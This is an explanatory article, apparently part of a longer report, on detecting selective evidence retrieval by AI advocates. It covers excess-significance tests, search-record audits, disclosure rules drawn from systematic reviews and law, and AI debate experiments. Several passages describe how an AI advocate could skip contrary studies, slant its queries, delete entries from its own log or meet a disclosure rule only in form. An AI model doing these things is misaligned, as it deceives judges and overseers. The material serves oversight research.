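The excess significance test checks whether a set of trials reports more statistically significant results than the trials' power makes likely. A trial's power is the chance that it will find a significant result if the treatment has an effect of a given size. *Excess success in articles on object-based attention* gives the example of four experiments, each with 80% power. All four will succeed only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time, so long runs of reported success should arouse suspicion.

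John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos introduced the test in 2007 in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*. The auditor estimates the power of each trial, adds these figures to get the expected number of significant results, and compares it with the actual number. If each of the ten trials of treatment X had 50% power, the auditor would expect five significant results. Suppose all nine favourable trials were significant. The chance of nine or more is then

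(10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 11/1024 ≈ 0.01

since there are ten ways for exactly one trial to fail and one way for none to fail. The answer depends heavily on the assumed power:

| Power of each trial | Chance of nine or more significant results |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.38 |

The list looks suspicious if the trials had 50% power, but ordinary if they had 80%. The auditor cannot determine the trials' power directly from their results, because power depends on the treatment's true effect, which is in dispute. A common approach is to use the average effect found in the trials, but that average is too high if the advocate has chosen the most successful ones. For a trial whose real power is 50%, overestimating the effect by about 43% raises the apparent power to 80%, so the advocate's selection would make a suspicious list look ordinary.

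Underestimating the average power can lead to the opposite mistake, making an unbiased set of studies look biased, according to a post on the blog Replication Index. The method works best when all the studies measure roughly the same effect, which may not be true of trials with different doses and patients.

Ten trials are also very few for this test. Ioannidis and Trikalinos tried it on eight meta-analyses with more than 50 studies each and found a clear or possible excess in six. They recommend combining many related meta-analyses. *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases* does this by adding up the expected and observed numbers across all the meta-analyses it covers. An auditor could similarly add up the numbers from many briefs by the same advocate.

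#### Who left the trials out

Neither method can distinguish an advocate's selection from publication bias. Suppose 30 small trials of treatment X found no benefit, and the advocate cites none of them. Their researchers may never have published them, or the advocate may have read all 30 and left them out. The ten cited trials are the same in both cases, so the funnel plot and the number of successes are identical.

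*Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* notes that improper sampling, analysis or reporting is difficult to identify in a single study but leaves a pattern across a set of studies. A judge cannot tell from the pattern which of these happened, whether the advocate or the original researchers were responsible, or how much the missing results matter. In *ROB-ME*, a tool for assessing missing evidence in systematic reviews, Page, Sterne and colleagues (2023) observe that existing methods help to show whether researchers withheld results, but not how much that changed the combined result.

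Both methods also need statistical results. An advocate arguing about a historical event or the meaning of a contract will cite letters, court rulings and expert opinions, which have no standard errors or statistical power. For those sources, the auditor has to build a reference pool and use the balance check.

The tests are more informative when an auditor has both a reference pool and numerical results, because the auditor can run them on the whole pool as well as on the list. Suppose every trial of treatment X had 50% power and every favourable trial was significant. The reference pool of 36 trials would have 14 significant results where the auditor would expect 18, so the published literature shows no excess. The advocate's list has nine where the auditor would expect five. The surplus must have arisen when the list was selected from the published literature, which points to the advocate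 or its search engine. If the pool instead had 32 significant results, the literature would be suspect, and even a representative list would give the judge too favourable a view of the treatment.

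## Inspecting the search record and requiring adverse evidence

A balance check can show that an advocate's list is not a fair sample, but it can't show whether the advocate or the search engine left out the contrary documents. To find out, an auditor needs the search record. With that record, a judge can also require the advocate to disclose evidence against its own side, because the auditor can check the disclosure against what the search returned.

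### What a complete record contains

| Entry | What the search tool should save | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Model version, instructions, assigned position, start and end times | Whether the advocate ran other searches and discarded them |
| Query | Exact wording, filters, search engine, date | Whether the wording or a filter kept documents out |
| Result | Title, snippet and rank of every result, opened or not | What the advocate could have opened |
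| Opening | How much text the tool delivered, and any error | Whether the advocate skipped a document or failed to load it |
| Citation | The passage behind each cited claim | Whether the advocate read what it cites |
| Stop | Whether the advocate chose to stop or reached a limit | Whether it had room to look further |

The search record has to include the filters because a model can use them to exclude a contrary study that was in its training data. For example, it could leave out a large 2023 study by limiting the search to 2015–2022. The record also has to cover every run, or somebody could search ten times and hand over only the record that looks fairest.

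People keep poor records of their own searches. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, tried to repeat 453 database searches from 100 medical reviews. Only 10.4% returned a number of results within 10% of the original, and six searches differed by more than 1,000%. Only one review gave enough detail to repeat all its searches. A search tool can log everything as it happens. It should save the results as well as the queries, because the same query may return different documents a month later.

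### Reading the record as a funnel

Suppose an advocate has to argue that a four-day working week raises output. It sends 12 queries, nine of them worded to favor the claim, such as "four-day week productivity gains". After the auditor merges duplicates, the results contain 60 studies. Of these, 25 are contrary, meaning they found no gain or a fall in output. The advocate opens 20 studies and cites ten.

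| Stage | Supporting | Contrary | Contrary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 35 | 25 | 42% |
| Opened | 17 | 3 | 15% |
| Cited | 9 | 1 | 10% |

The advocate opened 49% of the supporting studies in its search results but only 12% of the contrary ones. Of the 24 contrary studies that it found but did not cite, it had opened only two.

A judge can also apply the balance check's calculation to the opening and citing stages separately. If the advocate had opened 20 of the 60 studies at random, the chance of opening three or fewer contrary ones would be only about 0.3%. If it had picked its ten citations at random from the 20 studies it did open, the chance of citing at most one contrary study would be 50%. Chance could therefore easily explain which of the opened studies it cited, but is a very poor explanation for which studies it opened.

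The search engine's ranking might still explain why the advocate opened mostly supporting studies, if most of the contrary ones were far down the page. But suppose the top two results for each query, 24 in all, were 14 supporting studies and ten contrary ones. If the advocate opened 13 of the supporting studies and two of the contrary ones, ranking can't account for the difference.

The record is least informative about the effect of the queries, because it doesn't list the documents that no query returned. Comparing the results of different queries can still suggest whether their wording mattered. Suppose each query contributed five of the 60 studies. The nine queries worded to favor the claim returned 45, of which 15 (33%) were contrary, and the other three returned 15, of which ten (67%) were contrary. The wording probably mattered, though the other three queries may have been worded against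 the claim. To count what all 12 missed, the auditor needs a reference pool. If counter-retrieval found 30 more contrary studies, the queries would have missed more contrary studies than were lost at the opening stage.

To read the record this way, the auditor has to label all 60 studies, including the 40 that the advocate never opened.

### What each loss says about intent

Queries worded to favor the claim are weak evidence of intent, since a model may simply repeat the words of its assignment. People with no side to argue also write queries that miss relevant studies. *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews* (Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés, 2019) examined 137 published search strategies and found that 78.1% contained an error that could cause them to miss relevant records. More than half left out synonyms. The order of the queries can be stronger evidence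 than their wording. If "four-day week output" returned mostly contrary studies and the advocate next searched for "four-day week success stories", it may have been trying to avoid the contrary evidence.

Skipped results are stronger evidence, because the advocate saw a title and a snippet before it decided. The auditor can check whether the snippets revealed the findings. Suppose 20 of the 25 contrary results had snippets that did, with phrases like "output fell by 4%", and the advocate opened none of them but opened three of the five whose snippets were uninformative. This pattern suggests that it chose which results to open by the direction of their findings. If the contrary studies had been behind paywalls or in a language the tool handled badly, the record would show failed attempts to open them or a different pattern of skipping.

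An advocate that opened a study but did not cite it had access to the text, but it may have had a good reason to leave the study out, such as a tiny sample. Even if the advocate clearly chose studies by which side their results favored, that does not prove it intended to deceive, because its assignment was to argue for a position rather than survey the evidence.

A model can open contrary documents and still give the wrong answer, as MiniMax M2.5 often did in Xiao and Yu's experiments, so a record with no losses does not prove fairness either.

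### What systematic reviewers do

Systematic reviewers, like advocates, decide which studies their readers see. Medical researchers have developed several methods for making those decisions visible, and other researchers have tested whether those methods work.

#### Registering the search in advance

Reviewers can write a protocol that fixes the question, the search and the rules for including studies, and register it publicly. *Establishing a Minimum Dataset for Prospective Registration of Systematic Reviews* explains that reviewers who set the rules before they know the studies have less room to choose studies by their findings. The main register for health research is PROSPERO, which the University of York opened to everyone free of charge. *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO* recommends registering before screening begins, but says the register accepts reviews until data extraction is finished.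 By then, reviewers know a good deal about the results.

Many reviewers depart from their protocols. *Comparison of Reporting and Transparency in Published Protocols and Publications* found that 26 of 35 umbrella reviews, which are reviews of other reviews, had searched differently from their plan. The reviewers explained only 16 of the 39 differences. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* found that only 22.4% of 129 registered reviews of light therapy departed from their protocol, mostly in minor ways such as adding a database. A change need not be biased, since reviewers may drop a planned outcome because no study measured it.

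It is uncertain whether registration makes reviews more complete. According to *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews*, reviews with a published protocol tend to meet more quality standards, but they do not seem to report their methods more completely. Careful researchers may also be more likely to publish a protocol, which could explain the higher quality.

An AI advocate could register a search plan in seconds. For the four-day week, it might commit to running four queries for the claim, four against and four neutral, and to opening the top three results of each. The search tool would timestamp the plan before running the first query. Software could then compare the plan with the search log and list every departure, which nobody does routinely for human reviews. The advocate should be allowed to depart from the plan if it gives a reason, because searchers often learn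 better search terms as they read.

#### Reviewing the queries

An advocate can also register a slanted plan, so somebody else should read the queries before the search is run. Librarians do this with a checklist called PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies). It covers how well the search translates the question, how it combines terms, and its subject headings, free-text words, spelling, syntax, limits and filters. Duffy and Lefebvre, in *Peer reviewing search strategies*, report that a review with the checklist took less than two hours. They found no research on whether it improves the finished systematic review.

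There is some evidence that peer review improves the search. Duffy and Lefebvre summarise a 2018 study by Spry and Mierzwinski-Urban that compared search results before and after peer review for a sample of 200 rapid reviews from Canada's health technology agency. The revised search found additional records in 75% of the cases investigated, but only 4% of those records ended up in the reports. The original searches were quick, so they had more room for improvement than thorough searches would. The revisions may also have lost some relevant records.

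Review after the search has finished seems to help less. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 400 manuscripts at three medical journals. For half of the manuscripts, the editors invited a librarian or information specialist as an extra reviewer. Among manuscripts that were revised and resubmitted, the share with adequately reported searches was 4.4 percentage points higher in the invitation group (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 10.7), and the risk of bias in the searches was almost the same in both groups. Editors did reject more manuscripts in the invitation group (98 compared with 70), so a late reviewer can apparently help to stop a poor review more easily than repair it.

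For an AI advocate, a second model could check the 12 queries before the search tool accepts them. It would flag the nine that contain words like "gains" and "success" and request the query "four-day week no effect on output". PRESS was designed to catch mistakes, so the reviewer's checklist would need an extra item on whether the queries favour one side.

#### Counting what was left out

Under the current PRISMA reporting guideline, *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), reviewers should publish the full search strategy for every source and the number of documents at each stage from search to inclusion. They should also cite excluded studies that appear to qualify and explain why they excluded them. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* adds that reviewers should state contentious exclusions clearly in the report.

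For the four-day week, such a report would show that the advocate found 60 studies, did not open 40 of them (22 of which were contrary), and opened but did not cite another ten (two of which were contrary). The advocate would then have to give a reason for leaving out each study it had opened. A judge could easily disprove "not relevant" for a study of 2,900 workers on exactly this question.

Human reviewers tend to report the easy numbers and omit the revealing ones. Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues (2022), in *Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews*, examined 300 reviews from late 2020, just before the current version of PRISMA appeared:

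| What the review reported | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Total records found | 100% |
| Full search strategy for at least one database | 71% |
| Records found in each database | 42% |
| Full search strategy for every database | 27% |
| At least one excluded article | 22% |

Of these reviews, 82% cited a reporting guideline, but Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence that those reviews were more complete than the rest. The newer version, PRISMA 2020, has not clearly changed this. *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review*, a study of emergency medicine journals, found that reviews that used PRISMA 2020 did significantly better on only one of 41 items.

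Enforcement may matter more than the checklist. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample, 64% of reviews in journals that specialise in evidence synthesis cited an excluded study, compared with 20% elsewhere, though only 14 reviews came from such journals. A search tool could enforce the rule by blocking a brief from being submitted until the advocate had accounted for every result.

### What lawyers have to disclose

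Systematic reviewers are supposed to be neutral. Lawyers are not, and the law still makes them disclose some things that hurt their case.

ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* describes a lawyer who finds a controlling case against her client that the other side has missed. Rule 3.3(a)(2) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules requires her to cite it. *Appellate Lawyers and the Truth* quotes the full rule, which covers only "directly adverse" authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows about and opposing counsel has not disclosed. This duty overrides even the duty to keep a client's secrets. The lawyer can still argue that the case differs from her client's or that the court should overrule it. The comment to the version published by North Dakota Courts describes her task as presenting the client's case with persuasive force,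 qualified by candour to the court.

This rule covers legal authority but not unfavourable facts. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* describes a wider duty to disclose facts when no opponent is present, and that duty is the better model for consultancy.

American prosecutors must also disclose material evidence that favours the defence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the state had withheld a statement in which John Brady's companion admitted carrying out the killing for which both men were convicted. The US Supreme Court held that suppressing favourable evidence after the defence has asked for it violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Brady won a new hearing on his punishment, but his conviction stood. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the court added that prosecutors must learn of favourable evidence known to others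 working on the case, including the police. A prosecutor who discloses such evidence can still argue for conviction. The rule's weakness is that the prosecutor decides before the trial whether evidence is material enough to disclose.

Civil courts differ in how much harmful evidence each side must disclose. In US federal courts, each side must first disclose the documents it may use to support its own case, and it generally has to hand over harmful ones only when the opponent makes a valid request. Standard disclosure in England and Wales requires each side to make a reasonable search and list documents that harm its own case. Both systems protect confidential legal advice and let each side argue about what the documents mean.

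Compliance with these duties is hard to measure because documents that lawyers successfully hide rarely enter the statistics. Breaches of the rule on legal authority are easier to catch, since judges can look up published cases themselves. The National Registry of Exonerations reported in 2020 that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defence in 44% of 2,400 cases in which a convicted person was later cleared. The rate for all prosecutions may differ, because the sample contains only wrongful convictions that came to light. Still, these cases show that a disclosure duty can fail in serious cases when the person who holds the evidence also decides what to disclose.

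### A disclosure rule for AI advocates

A rule for AI advocates could combine these duties with the published count from PRISMA:

1. The advocate runs at least three queries worded against the claim.
2. It names the three strongest contrary documents in its search results and states what each found.
3. It reports how many supporting and contrary documents the results contained.
4. It may then argue against all three documents as hard as it likes.

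The rule has to cover everything in the search results. If it covered only documents the advocate had opened, as the lawyers' "known to" standard might suggest, the four-day week advocate would not have to disclose the 22 contrary studies it skipped, and it would have a reason to open fewer documents.

The count in step 3 prevents false balance when few results are contrary. In the four-day week case, the judge would learn that 42% of the results were contrary, which could not be learned from the list of ten or the three named studies.

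An advocate could still comply in form only:

- It could name contrary studies of 40, 60 and 85 workers and leave out the one of 2,900.
- It could write "against" queries so odd that they return nothing.
- It could name three reports of a single study.
- It could describe each study only by its faults.

To prevent the first of these, the auditor should define "strongest" before the search, for example as the largest studies that meet the inclusion rule. Spot checks would be a poor substitute. If one of the 25 contrary studies is the large one, drawing five at random finds it only 20% of the time, while sorting all 25 by size always finds it. A second model can review the queries, as under PRESS, and merge reports of the same study. To counter slanted descriptions, the tool could copy each study's main result next to the advocate's summary.

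For sources without sample sizes, such as letters or court rulings, a separate model could rank the contrary documents by how much they damage the claim. That ranking depends on judgement, so an advocate may reasonably dispute it. But an advocate that leaves out an obviously stronger document has broken the rule, and the judge can penalise it.

### When the record has gaps

A judge with an incomplete record may do worse than a judge with no record. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in a related task, checking whether a cited document was still in force. They used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. For example, an answer might cite the 2001 email standard for a date after its replacement came out in 2008.

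Four models acted as judges. Each saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new standard, but no sentence saying that the new one replaced the old. In some conditions, it also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

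| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | Warning that record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with the documents alone, and the judges let nearly all the missed citations pass without comment. Deleting a different random half produced the same drop. Even with the true statement "No replacement recorded," no judge did as well as it had without a record. The note "no further contrary results recorded" in a search record could mislead a judge in the same way, even if it is true.

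Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost detections for three judges, but not for Gemma. It also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of them replaced when it had no record, none when it had the damaged record, and eight again when the damaged record came with the warning. After the warning, it seems to have gone back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the record case by case.

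The judges may have had no way to report a conflict between the record and the documents. When the researchers added an option to do so, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, but the other three models each used it for at most three. A form for AI judges should therefore include this option, though many judges may ignore it.

The experiment covers one collection of documents and four models, and it used a list of replacements rather than a log of searches. The deletions were also random, whereas an advocate would delete whatever hurt its case. Suppose the four-day week advocate wrote its own record and left out the 22 contrary studies that it never opened. The judge would see 38 results, three of them contrary, and it would appear that the advocate had opened every contrary study it found.

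The search tool should write the search record and send it straight to the auditor, and the advocate should have no other way to search. If the tool numbers each entry, a deletion leaves a visible gap. The auditor can also have the judge assess the documents before and after seeing the record, and investigate any answer that changes. When part of the record is missing, the label should identify the missing part. "Results of queries 7 to 9 missing" is more useful than a general warning because the auditor can rerun those queries.

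## Setting an opposing advocate to find the omissions

A disclosure rule makes an advocate report evidence that hurts its own case, so the advocate has a reason to disclose as little as the rule allows. A rival, meaning a second advocate assigned the opposite side, has a reason to show the judge that evidence. Adding a rival turns consultancy into debate. Economists have worked out when this should reveal all the evidence, and researchers have tested parts of the idea on law students and AI systems. Most of those tests gave both sides the same material, so they could not show whether a rival would find a missing document.

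### Why a rival produces what the first advocate left out

Suppose the advocate for treatment X leaves out the largest trial, which had 600 patients and found no benefit. Because the trial hurts the case for X, it helps an opposing advocate, who only has to find it and cite it. The opposing advocate doesn't have to show that the omission was deliberate.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition of this kind reveals everything relevant. In its model, the parties can withhold evidence, but the decision-maker can verify whatever they show. A single party may be enough if the decision-maker knows what evidence could exist and what the party wants, because the decision-maker can then infer that withheld evidence is unfavourable to that party (the unravelling argument). If the decision-maker lacks that knowledge or the sophistication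 to draw the inference, adding competitors does not generally solve the problem. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for such knowledge or sophistication.

The five-way example used for unravelling shows why opposed interests help. In it, a trusting judge takes silence to mean that 50% of the trials were favourable. If the true share is 25%, a lone advocate says nothing and the judge's estimate stays at 50%, but a rival who wants the lowest possible estimate would prove that the share is 25%. If the true share is 75%, the advocate would prove it. One side always gains by correcting a wrong estimate, so the judge doesn't need to be suspicious of either side.

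As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want the judge to know it. That party must also have the evidence. If the rival in the example had never learned the true share, the judge would still estimate 50%.

#### Paying for two searches

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the parties already have their evidence, but an AI advocate has to search for it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) studied how to pay people to gather evidence when the payment can depend only on the final decision. They found that paying two advocates can be cheaper than paying one neutral investigator.

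In a simple version of their argument, a health agency can expand the use of treatment X, withdraw it or change nothing. Searching for evidence in favour of the treatment costs $100 of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. Searching for evidence against it takes the same effort and is equally likely to succeed. The agency acts if it receives evidence on one side only, and changes nothing if it receives evidence on both sides or neither. It cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it pays a bonus when it changes the treatment's use.

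An investigator who makes one search earns the bonus 30% of the time. Making both searches raises this only to

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

because the second discovery can cancel the first. To make those extra 12 percentage points worth $100 of effort, the bonus has to be at least $833. The agency then pays 0.42 × $833, or about $350 on average, for $200 of effort.

If two advocates were each paid a bonus only when their own side won, each would have a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% chance of earning it. A bonus of $476 is enough to persuade each of them to search, and the agency pays $200 on average for the pair. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would persuade a lone investigator to make a second search. A lone investigator who found evidence on both sides would also earn more by hiding half of it.

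The result depends on the agency not being able to reward evidence directly. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that do reward evidence directly, and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones. AI models don't need a salary, but training a model by rewarding decisive verdicts creates the same problem, because a second search can undo the result of the first and lose the model its reward.

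How hard one advocate searches also depends on its opponent. In a laboratory test of a related theory, *Information Gatekeepers* reports that adversaries searched more when their own costs were low and their opponent's were high. A judge who changes one advocate's search budget may therefore change how hard both search.

### Law students who had to buy their facts

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether opposing lawyers find and present more evidence. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend after the friend knocked him down. The only issue was whether he had acted in self-defence. Each student had five chances to buy facts, at a rising price, and then chose which to pass on to the judge.

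Half the students were partisan. They had to advance one party's interests, and their pay partly depended on the verdict. The others were neutral and had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Students also learned whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral. The researchers controlled what share of the facts favoured the student's side. The table shows the average number of facts students bought.

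| Student's role | Opponent's role | 25% of facts favourable | 50% favourable | 75% favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 19.0 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| Neutral | Partisan | 21.5 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| Partisan | Neutral | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.5 |
| Partisan | Partisan | 27.5 | 19.6 | 17.0 |

Partisan lawyers bought significantly more facts than neutral ones when most of the facts were against their side, but not when the evidence was even or in their favour.

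Partisan lawyers passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients. Lind and colleagues scored each presentation from 0, for the same mix of facts that the student had found, to 1, for the greatest possible slant. Neutral lawyers averaged between 0.01 and 0.15 across conditions, and partisan lawyers between 0.81 and 0.97. Partisan lawyers were slightly less selective against a partisan opponent, averaging 0.85 overall, compared with 0.95 against a neutral one. Lind and colleagues found this somewhat unexpected. Perhaps admitting a damaging fact does less harm if the opponent is likely to reveal it anyway.

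These figures suggest that two partisan lawyers can make a case look closer than it is. When a quarter of the facts favour one side, that side's lawyer buys 27.5 facts, and about seven of them help. The stronger side's lawyer buys 17, and about 13 help. If each lawyer passed on only the helpful facts, 35% of the facts reaching the judge would favour the weaker side, compared with 25% of the facts available.

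### Early AI debates and selective quotation

The first experiments on AI debate mostly used a story or article that the advocates could read and the judge could not. This setup imitates cases where an advocate has read more than the judge, and it lets the advocates quote selectively.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who heard human advocates were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, where a single advocate argues for one answer and chooses all the quotations. Consultants quoted more of the story, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5% in debates, but those arguing for the wrong answer still deceived the judge 40% of the time.

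In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the advocate for the right answer failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from that advocate, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. With GPT-4 as the advocate, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 used evidence poorly, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

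*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, reported better results with AI advocates on the same kind of reading task. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, and making the advocates more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared several set-ups on nine tasks, with AI models as both advocates and judges. Debate beat consultancy, which uses a single advocate, on all nine. But that advocate had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Judges were clearly more accurate with debate than with no help only where the advocates had an article the judge had not seen. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

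Debate therefore seems to help most when it gives the judge evidence, which a judge facing one-sided retrieval needs. But it worked no better than giving the judge the article. If the auditor can find the missing trials and the judge has time to read them, an opposing advocate may add little.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. A lone advocate convinced the judge as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When an opposing advocate also argued, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

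### Judges who already had an opinion

The judges of those stories began with no opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, instead used 121 claims about COVID-19 on which many people had strong views, such as the claim that cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half were sceptical. Each judge gave an answer, read three rounds of argument and asked questions during them, then answered again.

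GPT-4o played all the advocates. The researchers searched Google for each claim and put a selection of accurate and misleading sources into the advocates' prompts. The judges saw only the arguments, so they could not check citations or look for missing ones. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Lone advocate: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
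| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate when they heard a debate than when they heard a lone advocate. The gain was 15 points for mainstream judges and about five for sceptical ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The average for lone advocates hides large effects in both directions:

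| Judge's first answer | Lone advocate's position | Sessions | Judge correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 135 | 89.6% |
| Correct | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Correct | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after hearing only the case for the wrong one. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges in this position were still correct at the end. A lone advocate for the truth was also very effective, but judges could not know which kind of advocate they had.

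Judges who were initially correct were less likely to switch to the wrong answer after a debate (12% to 20%, depending on how confident they had been) than after hearing a lone advocate (27% to 41%). Two AI models that rated the transcripts agreed that advocates had used conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates, but in only 43% to 56% of the sessions with a lone advocate.

Some of debate's advantage may come from its judges being better and more practised. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates because those 51 had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. However, debate also beat consultancy with AI judges, which the researchers had not selected in this way. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, debate's lead was 19 points.

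Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided this problem by having each person judge only one session. Their experiments involved 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advocates. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone advocate left it nearly unchanged (51.3% to 48.8%).

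The improvement is substantial, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time. The starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers balanced the sample so that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the fall. When Carro and colleagues had groups of identical AI judges deliberate, minorities that began with the right answer often gave it up, and they did so more often than minorities with the wrong answer adopted the right one. An auditor should therefore test each AI judge on questions with known answers before relying on it to judge a debate.

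### When an AI judge benefits from a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated why results with AI judges vary. They used programming and logic problems with known solutions. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic had no assigned side, so it was closer to an auditor than to an advocate.

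Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement and treat it as evidence without checking it. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

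Where the critic helped, most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Removing the rebuttals after the first critique did not measurably change the result. For treatment X, the critic would similarly give the judge a single list of omitted trials, and the judge would open each one. The comparison is imperfect because Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem, whereas a judge of treatment X doesn't know what is missing.

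### When a rival fails

#### Neither side wants the document

If two advocates argue over whether treatment X or treatment Y is better, neither gains by citing a trial in which both did no better than placebo. This setup doesn't meet the condition that somebody must want the judge to know the truth, so the judge can still end up believing that one of the treatments works, however fiercely the advocates argue.

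The judge can partly prevent both advocates from omitting evidence that hurts them both by adding a third advocate to argue that neither treatment works, or by asking a yes-or-no question about each treatment separately. Counter-retrieval also helps, because an auditor who has no side can report a trial that weakens both cases.

#### Both sides miss the document

Of the 21 unfavourable trials that the advocate for treatment X left out, 14 never appeared in its search results. A rival that sent the same queries to the same search engine could find at most the other seven. A rival assigned to argue against X would probably write different queries, but no query will find a trial that the engine doesn't index.

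Using the same model for both advocates adds another shared weakness. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, discuss whether a set of evidence supported a claim. Ji points out that discussion cannot reveal a source that none of the copies received.

The second round of discussion mostly repeated the first, and the copies of the model tended to make the same mistakes. When Ji rewrote the instructions to improve the panel, it still got the same 49 of 120 test questions wrong under every version. These agents were judging evidence instead of competing to win, so advocates with opposite assignments might add more, but copies of one model would still have the same knowledge.

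#### One advocate is better than the other

A strong advocate can beat a weak rival even with the worse case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured this using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the real judges. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides of every case, and 20 judge set-ups decided between randomly chosen pairs of arguments.

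Each model was equally likely to argue either side, so if only the merits mattered, every model would have won about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

These were hard cases with no agreed answer, so a win for the stronger advocate was not necessarily a mistake. In one version, the advocates also received a summary of the arguments from the real case, and for most judges the stronger advocates' advantage stayed about the same. The weaker advocates therefore probably did not lose mainly because they missed good arguments. Since every advocate worked from a summary of the same facts, Suttle and Lillis measured skill at arguing but not at searching, and a weaker opposing advocate that also searched badly could do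 even worse.

Using one model for both sides gives them equal skill but also the same blind spots. Two different models avoid some of these but may be unevenly matched. With four runs, a judge can have each model argue each side, as in the side-swap comparison, and combine the documents they find.

#### Style sways the judge

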